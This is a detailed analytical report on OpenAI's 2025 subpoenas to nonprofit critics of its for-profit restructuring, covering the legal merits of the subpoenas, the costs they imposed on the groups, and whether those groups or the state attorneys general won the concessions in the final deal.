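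### What the recipients answered

Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote the most detailed reply to Kwon. He pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case. He said nonprofits file such briefs all the time, and it is highly unusual to subpoena them for it. He joked that Jennings must have a subpoena on its way too, since she had also filed a brief.

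He added that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed no amicus brief in the case. Like Encode, they had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. All four had also criticized Musk publicly, which makes it less likely that they were secretly working for him, although it does not rule out a donation. Page was not a neutral observer, because he had worked with several of the groups on the Not for Private Gain letter.

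Page overstated one point when he wrote that OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's effort by reading the group's brief. In the brief, Encode declared that only it and its lawyers had paid for the filing. That declaration did not identify donors who supported Encode in general, for example by funding salaries, so Kwon was correct that the brief did not disclose all of Encode's funding.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. OpenAI could reasonably want formal confirmation, but a narrow question about Musk would have been enough to get it. Bell said OpenAI instead asked for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance.

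The more basic disagreement was over whether opposing the restructuring was suspicious at all. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, wrote that most people working on AI safety were skeptical of OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. If so, a safety group's agreement with Musk on this point was very weak evidence that he was paying it.

### What the law allows

Under the federal rules, a party to a lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders if the documents are relevant to a claim or defense and the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. The bar for relevance is low, since a document does not have to prove anything by itself. But the party must also take reasonable steps to avoid unduly burdening outsiders, and a judge can penalize a party that does not, for example by making it pay their legal fees. Kwon's argument that lawyers would narrow the requests later is incomplete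 because this duty applies when a party issues the subpoena, not only after the recipient complains.

People outside a lawsuit can also object that the party subpoenaing them should first have sought the information from its opponent. In a different case, lawyers for Benjamin Mann, who left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, made this argument in *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025). It was available to the seven groups too. In July 2025 a magistrate judge had held that Musk must produce his business emails from all his companies, according to Mealey's in *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). OpenAI could have searched those emails for signs of payments to nonprofits before asking the nonprofits.

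The First Amendment also protects advocacy groups through the freedom to associate with others for a cause. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let the state obtain the civil rights group's membership lists, because exposure could scare people away from joining. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

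*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) is closer to OpenAI's case because it involved demands for documents in a private lawsuit. Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a group resisting disclosure must first show that disclosure would probably deter people from supporting it or speaking freely within it. The party demanding the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that it has drawn its request carefully and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. The court protected the campaign's internal messages but did not extend that protection to messages sent to outsiders.

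OpenAI would probably have had the best chance with request 4, about money from Musk, which was narrow, easy to answer and connected to the counterclaims. Musk's own emails might not have shown a payment made through someone else, so there was some reason to ask Encode. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the question bore on the lawsuit, given how speculative the links were. Page, who was otherwise very critical, accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence of Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well-founded. Page's view seems more accurate, since the judge had let the counterclaims proceed. Still, paying for criticism is not unlawful in itself, so proof of a donation might not have helped OpenAI much.

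Request 5, for all funders, would have been much more likely to fail. Request 4 already covered indirect gifts from Musk. OpenAI's best argument is that Encode might not know who was funding one of its donors, so only a full list would let OpenAI check. But OpenAI could have asked only for donors who gave more than a certain amount, or agreed that only its outside lawyers would see the names. Without such limits, it would have collected the names of people with no connection to Musk, the exposure that the association cases are meant to prevent.

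O'Leary's explanation made the request harder to defend, because she wanted to know about backers with stakes in any competitor, but the counterclaims named only Musk and xAI. Page noted that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. Wanting to know whether an early investor in Anthropic had given money to Encode, for example, would not have met the test in *Perry*.

Request 7, for everything on SB 53, fails on relevance even before any First Amendment objection, because the bill was not an issue in Musk's lawsuit. The part about Musk's involvement was defensible, but the rest covered Encode's whole effort to pass a law that OpenAI was trying to change. *Perry* might not have protected Calvin's messages to legislators, who were outside Encode, but OpenAI would first have had to explain how those messages related to Musk's donations or his bid. Kwon said the "hundreds"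 of other words in the requests showed that Musk was the real concern. They do show that OpenAI was interested in Musk, but not why it also asked for documents unrelated to him.

Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reported that on 29 July Judge Gonzalez Rogers struck out 16 of OpenAI's defenses, which Musk had attacked for offering "neither legal authority nor factual allegations". Documents that could support only those defenses were therefore no longer relevant when OpenAI served the groups in August.

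### The magistrate judge's rebuke

No court appears to have ruled on the subpoenas to the seven groups. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "even chastised" OpenAI over its demands for evidence. Mowshowitz took this as a judgment on demands like those made of Encode, but the ruling was about something else.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson handled pretrial disputes for the trial judge in Musk's case, as MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) shows. In August OpenAI asked for an order requiring Meta to produce documents about any bid for OpenAI. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over their documents on the bid, and that the rest was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from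 Meta* (2025).

On 29 August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about the bid and Meta's role in it, ruling that the subject must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge who, that same month, was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow this kind of evidence after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The quotation probably comes from the same ruling, since the subject and month match.

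The judge may also have had the nonprofits in mind, but neither account mentions it. The ruling bore directly on the last of the nine requests to Encode, which was about the bid. It also weakened the justification for the questions about Meta, whose main connection to the case was its possible role in the bid. OpenAI still served the Future of Life Institute with a broad subpoena five weeks later.

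### Criticism from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas on X the day Calvin described them. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, The Decoder reported. He was speaking for himself and did not give his opinion of SB 53.

Achiam agreed with Kwon about Musk, who he said was "certainly out to get us". But he thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight Musk with and could engage productively on bills like SB 53. He compared the episode to the 2024 dispute over exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticizing OpenAI. OpenAI had corrected that mistake, and he learned from it that the company could lose people's trust by even seeming to put "the little guy in our crosshairs". He warned that powerful organizations go wrong through "many small choices that are all borderline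 but get no pushback".

Achiam's objection was unusual for a senior employee during a lawsuit, and it shows that OpenAI's opponents were not the only ones who objected. It is weak evidence about motive, though, because Achiam did not describe how OpenAI had decided to issue the subpoenas or accuse anyone of intending to intimidate.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee who had joined the brief against the restructuring, thought Lee's description of the subpoenas as a "scorched earth" tactic was extremely hyperbolic.

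Lee's explanation could account for the breadth of the requests, but Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did not offer it. He called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation" and did not say that OpenAI's lawyers had gone too far. Even if nobody at OpenAI had planned the breadth of the requests, Kwon stood by them afterwards. Calvin believed that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The requests about SB 53 and all funders are consistent with either intimidation or careless drafting, and OpenAI has released no internal records that would show which it was.

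### How the demands ended

A recipient who objects to a subpoena in writing does not have to hand over the documents unless the other side gets a court order. Encode objected in writing, telling OpenAI that it would not produce any documents because Musk did not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account differed slightly. He said that lawyers for the two sides had civil exchanges, and that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's lawyers stopped responding after the formal objection. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, referring to the period for gathering evidence.

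By the time he spoke to Field that October, Johnston had also avoided producing most of what OpenAI wanted, after finding a lawyer who told him he did not have to comply in full. No public account shows that LASST, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation or the Future of Life Institute handed over documents, or that OpenAI asked a judge to force them to.

OpenAI may never have properly served its subpoena on CANI, since Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) says only that OpenAI "tried" to subpoena the group. OpenAI then complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. According to ChainCatcher, OpenAI alleged that CANI might have fabricated the identity of its leaders and had failed to report its spending on AB 501. The commission does not appear to have announced a result.

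OpenAI did not go to court over Encode's refusal, which suggests that it did not expect to win or did not think the documents were worth the effort. The magistrate judge's ruling would have made a win less likely. As of October 2025, OpenAI had produced no public evidence that Musk or Meta had paid for any of the seven groups' work on the restructuring.

Kwon continued to pursue Musk, and in April 2026 he wrote the letter asking the attorneys general to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). The magistrate judge had only postponed the questions about the bid, and OpenAI's claims against Musk are deferred to a later phase of the case. If that phase goes ahead, OpenAI could ask some of the same groups for documents again.

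## What did opposition cost the critics?

OpenAI's subpoenas took up working time and caused worry at the groups that received them, and the Midas Project says it could no longer buy insurance. The evidence comes almost entirely from the groups' own statements, and none of them appears to have published its legal bills or a count of staff hours. There is no public evidence that any of them closed, lost a funder or stopped campaigning because of the subpoenas.

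| Cost | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees | Encode's guess at what free lawyers saved it | Reported by the group |
| Staff time | General complaints, with no count of hours | Reported by the groups |
| Insurance | Johnston's account of insurers' refusals | Reported by the group |
| Credibility | Worry about the alleged link to Musk | Feared |
| Grants and meetings | No known loss | Feared |
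| Value of a former employee's shares | OpenAI's valuation has since risen | Feared, but did not happen |

### Legal bills and staff time

Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, though that is a rough estimate. The work still took time from a group that had three full-time employees and whose founder, Sneha Revanur, was still in college, Goldman reported.

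Calvin had to deal with the subpoena while he was trying to get SB 53 through the California legislature, a time he called the "most stressful period of my professional life". He has not said how long the subpoena took, but if it took half his time for a month, Encode lost a sixth of its full-time capacity that month.

Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, told Field that such a subpoena is expensive whether the recipient complies or fights. Complying means searching all of the organization's records and writing detailed answers, and asking a judge to cancel the subpoena costs about as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. A recipient can also object in writing and wait, as Encode did. This is cheaper, but a small group then doesn't know whether a much larger opponent will take it to court.

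The Midas Project could less easily afford a lawyer. Johnston, its only employee, said the group's tax filing showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year. A legal bill of $30,000, within the range Calvin gave, would have taken more than 40 percent of that. Johnston found a lawyer but has not said what he paid.

The San Francisco Foundation is much larger, and Judith Bell complained to Field about distraction rather than expense. She said the subpoenas had become the story instead of "what's really at stake here". This hurt a coalition trying to draw attention to the charity's assets, but nobody can put a figure on the harm.

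### The insurance refusal

After OpenAI subpoenaed him, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance. He told Field that every insurer he approached turned him down, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore later reported in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston attributed the refusals to news coverage of how the lawsuit had drawn in his group.

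Johnston's word is the only evidence for this, but it is plausible. An insurer that covers legal costs wants to know how likely a customer is to need a lawyer, and a one-person watchdog that has just received two subpoenas from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a bad risk. Insurers could have reached that conclusion without OpenAI intending it. Johnston himself hedged, saying that making a group uninsurable would be one way to constrain its speech, and "maybe that's what's happened to us".

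The refusal may matter more than the subpoenas. The Midas Project publishes accusations against some of the world's richest companies, and if one of them sued it for defamation, it would have to pay for its own defense. None of the other six groups has reported the same problem.

### Did publicity bring in money?

Publicity may have helped the groups raise money, but no before-and-after accounts exist to show it. Nonprofits that use the calendar year could file their 2025 tax returns as late as November 2026, and those returns would show whether donations rose after Calvin's posts spread in October 2025. The 2026 returns would be more useful because they will cover a full year after the subpoenas became widely known.

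The known grants show only that funders did not abandon these groups. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave LASST $150,000 in its 2025 round, a third of it as matching money. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists Encode among the groups that could use more money after that round. The fund supports AI safety groups in general, so neither fact shows that the subpoenas attracted donors.

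Former employees had savings at risk. Markov, who still held OpenAI shares, told Fortune (2025) that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part in the case. Musk lost, and OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, including $122 billion of new money. If OpenAI issued no other shares in between, existing shares rose about 46 percent in value.

### Access to OpenAI, grants and officials

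There is little evidence on whether critics lost access to OpenAI, partly because they had little to begin with. Bell told Field that OpenAI's representatives did not answer the San Francisco Foundation's questions about the restructuring when they met. Johnston complained, in posts collected by thezvi, that OpenAI boasted of its "listening sessions" with community groups, then sent legal demands about an open letter that many of the same groups had signed.

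The best evidence on funding suggests that criticizing OpenAI did not automatically disqualify a group from a grant. In December 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit announced $40.5 million for more than 200 organizations. One of them, PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belonged to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. PICO California's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the network had received $450,000, more than twice the average grant, with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity.

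PICO was not one of the coalition's leaders, so its grant is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat the San Francisco Foundation or LatinoProsperity. Money can also soften criticism even when it comes without conditions. McKellar said PICO would stay in the coalition and urge the nonprofit to make more grants, which is a milder demand than moving the nonprofit's assets to an independent charity. But he did not say that PICO had dropped the stronger demand.

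In a separate dispute about chatbots and children, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, went from opposing OpenAI to working with it. Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that the group proposed a California ballot measure in the fall of 2025 and that OpenAI responded with a weaker one. Common Sense called this a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", but the two later agreed on a joint measure.

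Common Sense had some advantages that the restructuring's critics lacked. OpenAI had a reason to bargain, since voters might have passed the original measure, and Common Sense's chief executive had known Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for years. Partnership also had a drawback, because other child safety groups objected to the joint measure.

Encode kept its influence with lawmakers, at least on the bill it cared about most. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, several weeks after OpenAI demanded Encode's documents on it. Calvin's silence about the demand until the signing also did harm, because legislators voted without knowing that a company lobbying on the bill had asked for their private messages with its supporters.

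The state attorneys general don't appear to have shut out critics either. Bonta's office kept receiving letters from the coalition and later investigated OpenAI.

Groups that stayed silent for fear of losing money or meetings would leave no public trace. A researcher could test whether quiet groups did better by comparing the grant success rates of coalition members and other applicants to OpenAI's nonprofit, or by interviewing charities that declined to join the coalition. The attorneys general's calendars would show who got meetings. The known subpoenas do not follow a simple pattern of punishing the loudest critics. As of October 2025, the Tech Oversight Project had not reported receiving one, although it had published *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project.

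### The charge of working for Musk

In a talk at Amherst College about handling political opponents, Lehane said they should not be able to attack "without having to pay some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed. Lapowsky quotes the talk as a guide to OpenAI's behavior, but OpenAI told her that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of gathering evidence for the lawsuit.

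The subpoenas implied a link between Musk and groups that mostly wanted nothing to do with him. Coalition members told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this could undermine their credibility.

The Midas Project had the most complete answer. Kwon had called it "suddenly newly formed", and Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, which puts its founding at about March 2024. That timing gave Kwon some support, because Musk had recently filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, a state court case he later dropped. But the group was founded nine months before OpenAI published the plan it supposedly existed to oppose.

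Johnston added that the group had never taken money from Musk and had written that his management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", Landymore reported. On its donation page, The Midas Project rules out direct gifts from the companies it monitors and their leaders. This would cover gifts from Musk, as the head of xAI, but not money that arrives through another charity.

Encode denied any link to Musk, but Lapowsky reports that it has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from Musk. Musk's known gift to the institute dates from 2015, five years before Encode existed, so the funding is weak evidence that he had any part in Encode's work. The connection does help explain why OpenAI named the institute in its requests. The institute has also funded the center that publishes the magazine Lapowsky was writing for, so distant links like this are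 common in AI policy.

LASST is linked to a different competitor, Anthropic, through a $150,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had asked whether the critics' backers held stakes in competitors, and Tallinn did. But he has funded AI safety work for many years, Longterm Wiki lists 466 other grants by the fund behind the grant, and the information is public. Readers can reasonably consider his investment when they weigh LASST's arguments, but it is not evidence that Anthropic directed them.

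CANI faced the most serious accusation, which OpenAI made in a complaint to the Fair Political Practices Commission. Politico and Newsmax reported the complaint within days, so it could damage CANI's reputation whatever the commission decided. It probably did not affect the outcome of the group's bill, which its Assembly sponsor had already rewritten in March. O'Leary, who wrote the complaint, had been Newsom's chief of staff and later joined OpenAI as a vice president, so CANI faced an opponent with far better connections in Sacramento.

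There is little sign that the allegation that critics were working for Musk persuaded people who were not already on OpenAI's side. According to thezvi, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with safety advocates, told Kwon that the published requests did not support his account. But reactions on X are a poor measure of what donors or officials thought, and no donor or official has said publicly whether the allegation affected a decision.

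### What the dispute cost OpenAI

The harm to OpenAI was mostly reputational too. Achiam, its head of mission alignment, objected publicly. Former director Helen Toner praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected almost nobody working there knew about the subpoenas. If he was right, Calvin's posts informed OpenAI's staff as well as the public.

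The evidence that OpenAI lost employees over the restructuring or the subpoenas is weaker. A former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence contributed to some safety-focused staff leaving. But the researchers whose reasons are public, such as Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham, complained mainly about limits on what they could publish or interference with their research. Brundage left in October 2024, before OpenAI published its restructuring plan or subpoenaed anyone.

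Press coverage became worse for OpenAI when it used similar tactics elsewhere. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Lapowsky reported that OpenAI had asked for the extended family's mental health records and for eulogies and guest lists from his memorial service. These requests made it easier to believe that the nonprofits were right to see OpenAI's tactics against them as unusual. But they also suggest that OpenAI's lawyers ask for too much from opponents in general, which weakens the claim that they singled out advocates of AI regulation.

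Neither the criticism nor the delay seems to have hurt OpenAI financially. It completed the restructuring ten months after its first plan, still two months before the deadline attached to SoftBank's money, and the $122 billion investment came five months after the worst of the publicity. The critics cannot have caused the whole delay, because Delaware had opened its review before either coalition wrote.

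### What the groups did next

Members did not leave EyesOnOpenAI in large numbers after the subpoenas. The coalition had about 60 members when it petitioned Bonta in April 2025 and more than 60 in May 2026, according to Hoodline (2026). Two months later its leaders put the figure at "over 50" in a commentary in Fortune (2026). A few members may have left, or the leaders may have rounded differently.

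In January 2026 the coalition also planned to press OpenAI's nonprofit to diversify its investments in case the AI boom collapsed, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The nonprofit could do this without giving up its Class N stock. The coalition still wanted the assets to go to an independent charity, but the existing board could agree to diversify.

In May the coalition, whose members had received subpoenas, asked Bonta to make OpenAI hand over its documents on the Cerebras contract. ArcaMax reported that the coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers charities' transactions with their own directors. The argument is strongest for Altman and D'Angelo, who sit on the nonprofit's board, and weaker for Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, whom the coalition also named. OpenAI could reply that its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and that its business, not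 the charity, signed the contract.

The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026) summarizes a proposed ballot measure that would create a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board. The board would regulate research nonprofits that had moved charitable assets into a for-profit company, and could define what they still owed the public. This would have given California a permanent regulator for companies like OpenAI. It is unclear whether any of the subpoenaed groups backed the measure.

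The Midas Project and Encode turned to SB 53, the law OpenAI had asked Encode about. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. Calvin understood OpenAI's reply to be that the framework was ambiguous, and he told his followers that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026).

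The dispute was over whether the model could work autonomously enough to trigger the extra measures. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule this out, because an earlier, weaker model had already led tests of autonomous work. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, although high test scores do not settle how OpenAI's framework defines autonomy. About six months after receiving OpenAI's subpoenas, Johnston was publicly accusing the company again, apparently without insurance.

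Johnston also investigated a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which had published 94 largely machine-written articles under no named editor. He traced it to consultants connected with Leading the Future, a political fund that supports lighter AI regulation and whose donors include Brockman. itbb's *The Influence Machine* reports that Calvin received an interview request from the site, sent under a false name, before OpenAI's subpoena, although the site began publishing months after the subpoena. OpenAI began to distance itself from the fund in May 2026, and nothing ties the company directly to the site.

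LASST's partners in Not for Private Gain published their detailed review of OpenAI's promises in September 2026. Much less is known about what Ekō and CANI did after the restructuring. They may have moved on to other work, or their later campaigns may have attracted less attention.

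## Did the opposition win the concessions, or would they have come anyway?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were probably the main reason OpenAI changed its plan, because they could sue to stop it and OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025. The critics' letters may have influenced two of the terms, the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the return of the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI also had its own reasons to leave the nonprofit in control, including Musk's attempt to buy it.

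Six things could have caused the changes:

- **The states' reviews:** Jennings opened Delaware's on 9 October 2024, and Bonta's office was asking OpenAI questions by the end of that year.
- **The critics' letters:** The two coalitions wrote to the attorneys general in April and May 2025.
- **Musk:** He sued in federal court in August 2024 and bid for OpenAI in February 2025. Encode and the former employees tried to file briefs in his case.
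- **Investors' deadlines:** Part of SoftBank's money depended on a restructuring by the end of 2025.
- **Microsoft:** OpenAI needed its consent.
- **Concern about children:** Reports linked ChatGPT to suicides in the summer of 2025.

The opposition could have won a concession only if it acted before OpenAI made that concession. The case that it won the concession is stronger if the final terms match a demand that only the opposition made, or if the people involved say the opposition mattered. Even this evidence would not be proof, because OpenAI and the two states negotiated in private.

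### The order of events

OpenAI gave ground in stages:

- **December 2024:** It proposes that the nonprofit hold shares in the PBC but not control it.
- **17 February 2025:** The Financial Times reports that OpenAI is considering special voting rights for the nonprofit.
- **5 May:** OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- **15 May:** OpenAI's lawyers tell Bonta that the nonprofit alone will appoint the PBC's directors, but that the directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests.
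- **11 September:** OpenAI says that the PBC's charter will establish that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission".
- **27 and 28 October:** The two states announce the remaining terms, including the powers of the Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control by mid-May and accepted the safety rule later, so the two concessions may have different causes.

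Delaware's review came before all of these changes. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings opened it because of news that OpenAI planned to convert. The coalitions' letters arrived six months later, so they cannot have prompted it. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for "the last year and a half", which would put the start around April 2024, months before OpenAI published a plan. He may have been counting earlier inquiries into the company.

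Public Citizen was an even earlier critic, and lists five letters on the subject, the first from January 2024. The letters could have drawn Bonta's attention to OpenAI, but neither California nor Delaware has said that they did.

### Why the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI's leaders had discussed ending the nonprofit's formal control since at least February 2022, and they proposed it publicly in December 2024. They dropped the idea a little over four months later, so they were probably responding to pressure.

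Some of the pressure for these concessions came from Musk. His group bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported days later that OpenAI was weighing special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a hostile takeover. If every share carried the same vote, a buyer could win control of the PBC by buying enough of them. OpenAI's Class N stock prevents this because it carries the right to choose the directors, and only the nonprofit owns it.

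Not for Private Gain mentioned the report in a note to its November 2025 assessment. The report is awkward for the critics because OpenAI was considering something like the nonprofit's main power two months before the coalitions wrote. Public Citizen objected to the idea, complaining that a dual-class share structure would "immunize OpenAI's for-profit management from any meaningful accountability".

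Musk's bid also made the December plan harder to defend on price. Under that plan the nonprofit would have given up control, and the attorneys general would have asked what it received in return. In January the Financial Times had reported that it would receive a stake of about $30 billion. The value of that stake and Musk's offer are not quite comparable, but the nonprofit's directors would have had trouble explaining why they preferred a deal worth less than a third as much.

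If the nonprofit kept control, however, it was not selling anything. OpenAI's lawyers made this argument in their letter to Bonta. They called Musk's bid a sham and wrote that it would be irrelevant even if genuine, because the restructuring involved "no change in control". Whatever Musk intended, his offer gave OpenAI a financial reason to abandon the December plan.

OpenAI's change of course on 5 May also came soon after the critics' letters and new developments in the court case. The foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April, the former employees went to court on 11 April, and Not for Private Gain published its letter on 23 April. On 1 May Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's charitable trust claim to continue. Because all of this happened within four weeks, nobody can separate the effects of these events by timing alone.

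The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025) that perhaps the attorneys general listened to the public and pressed OpenAI to change, or perhaps the nonprofit's board "finally woke up" when it saw how people were reacting. The letters could have mattered in either case.

There is a similar problem with the power to dismiss the PBC's directors. Not for Private Gain (2025) noted in its second letter that, according to a Bloomberg report of 6 May, OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit would have this power. Not for Private Gain asked for it on 12 May, and OpenAI's lawyers confirmed it on 15 May in a reply to a different coalition. The sequence fits the critics' account, but three days is very little time for OpenAI to read the letter, change its plan and redraft that reply.

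The attorneys general deserve more credit than anyone else for the May reversal. They had the power to challenge the plan, they were already investigating it, and OpenAI named them when it explained its decision. On 30 December 2024, three days after OpenAI published its plan, Jennings told the court that she was examining whether a for-profit company would keep to the charity's purpose. She would probably have objected to the charity's loss of control even if neither coalition had written to her.

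### The rule on safety decisions

The critics have a better claim to credit for the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. On 12 May, Not for Private Gain asked both attorneys general to require that the PBC's certificate include a duty to put the mission first. OpenAI was not offering the rule on 15 May. In October, the states required such a provision but limited it to safety and security.

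Apart from the critics, nobody is known to have asked for this duty in 2025. The foundations wanted the assets moved to other charities, Musk wanted the court to stop the restructuring, and investors had no reason to want directors who ignored profit. The concession also matches the critics' proposal in its specifics, including the duty and the document to put it in.

However, Jennings's lawyers could have thought of it themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice says that from the start of her review she focused on keeping the PBC's financial interests from diluting OpenAI's safety mission. It said this after the deal, when it had reason to present the result as her original aim, but her December 2024 brief had raised a related question. Any Delaware corporate lawyer would also know that a PBC's directors have to balance interests.

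Not for Private Gain relied on section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate of incorporation to define and limit directors' powers. The attorneys general cited section 141(a), under which the board manages a corporation unless the law or the certificate provides otherwise. The difference is a small sign that the states' lawyers did their own drafting, although they could still have taken the idea from the letter.

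The critics can claim much less credit for the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model. OpenAI's board had already set out that authority in September 2024, and the states kept the committee under the nonprofit. Not for Private Gain did not mention the committee in its requests of April or May. It had asked more generally, in *An Open Letter* (2025), for a board with the information and independence "to push back against management". The states may have had that request in mind, but they chose a solution it did not describe.

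The concession on the Charter matches the safety groups' objections more closely. Encode, the former employees and Not for Private Gain had all warned that OpenAI might abandon its promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. The foundations did not ask for the promise in their petition, and OpenAI left it out of the December plan. The states then required the PBC to publish the Charter as its principles. OpenAI gave up little, since it decides which rivals qualify, but the safety groups are the most likely source of the concession.

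Some terms came from neither coalition. California Attorney General Rob Bonta was bargaining for the state's economy as well as for the charity. His memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars in annual economic benefit.

### The deaths linked to ChatGPT

In late August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies about chatbots that had sexually suggestive or manipulative conversations with children. About a week later, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI separately after reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT. According to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, they told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

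The reference to the mission connected a product's harm to the two officials' power over charities. Neither Meta nor Google had a charitable mission that they could invoke. The officials were also deciding whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring, so they could make safety a condition of accepting it.

On 11 September, within days of receiving the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI announced that the mission would guide the PBC's safety decisions. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta said on 23 September he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman and by OpenAI's response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. On 27 October, the date of California's memorandum, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete that these measures and private negotiations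 appeared to have persuaded the attorneys general not to challenge the restructuring.

The deaths alone probably did not produce the mission-only rule, since lawyers would need more than a few days to agree on it. But the deaths would have made it much harder for two elected officials to approve the deal without strong safety terms.

Public concern had little effect on the terms about young people, since OpenAI did not commit to any particular measure to protect them.

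### What the investors and Microsoft would accept

The investors' deadline gave the attorneys general much of their bargaining power. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a newsletter article, reports that half of the $40 billion round led by SoftBank was at risk. In an earlier article, Obsolete reported that SoftBank could claw back only $10 billion of the $30 billion it had invested.

If Bonta had sued in October 2025, even a weak case could have lasted past 31 December, and OpenAI could then have lost $10 billion to $20 billion whether or not it eventually won. OpenAI therefore had good reason to accept conditions that it might have defeated in court.

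The critics did not set the deadline, but it gave more power to anyone who could cause a delay. The coalitions could only ask for one. The judge could have caused one, but she had refused Musk's injunction and the trial date had moved to 2026. Only the two states and Microsoft could still cause a delay.

The investors' conditions also help explain which requests failed. OpenAI told the court in April 2025 that investors could withhold money, or get it back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. Not for Private Gain pointed out that meeting this condition did not obviously require ending nonprofit control. The profit caps were the part of the structure that investors found unfamiliar.

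The states won terms on control and safety, which investors tolerated, but OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' returns. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion around the time the restructuring closed. If investors had demanded an ordinary corporate board as firmly as they demanded ordinary shares, the attorneys general might have had to sue or give way.

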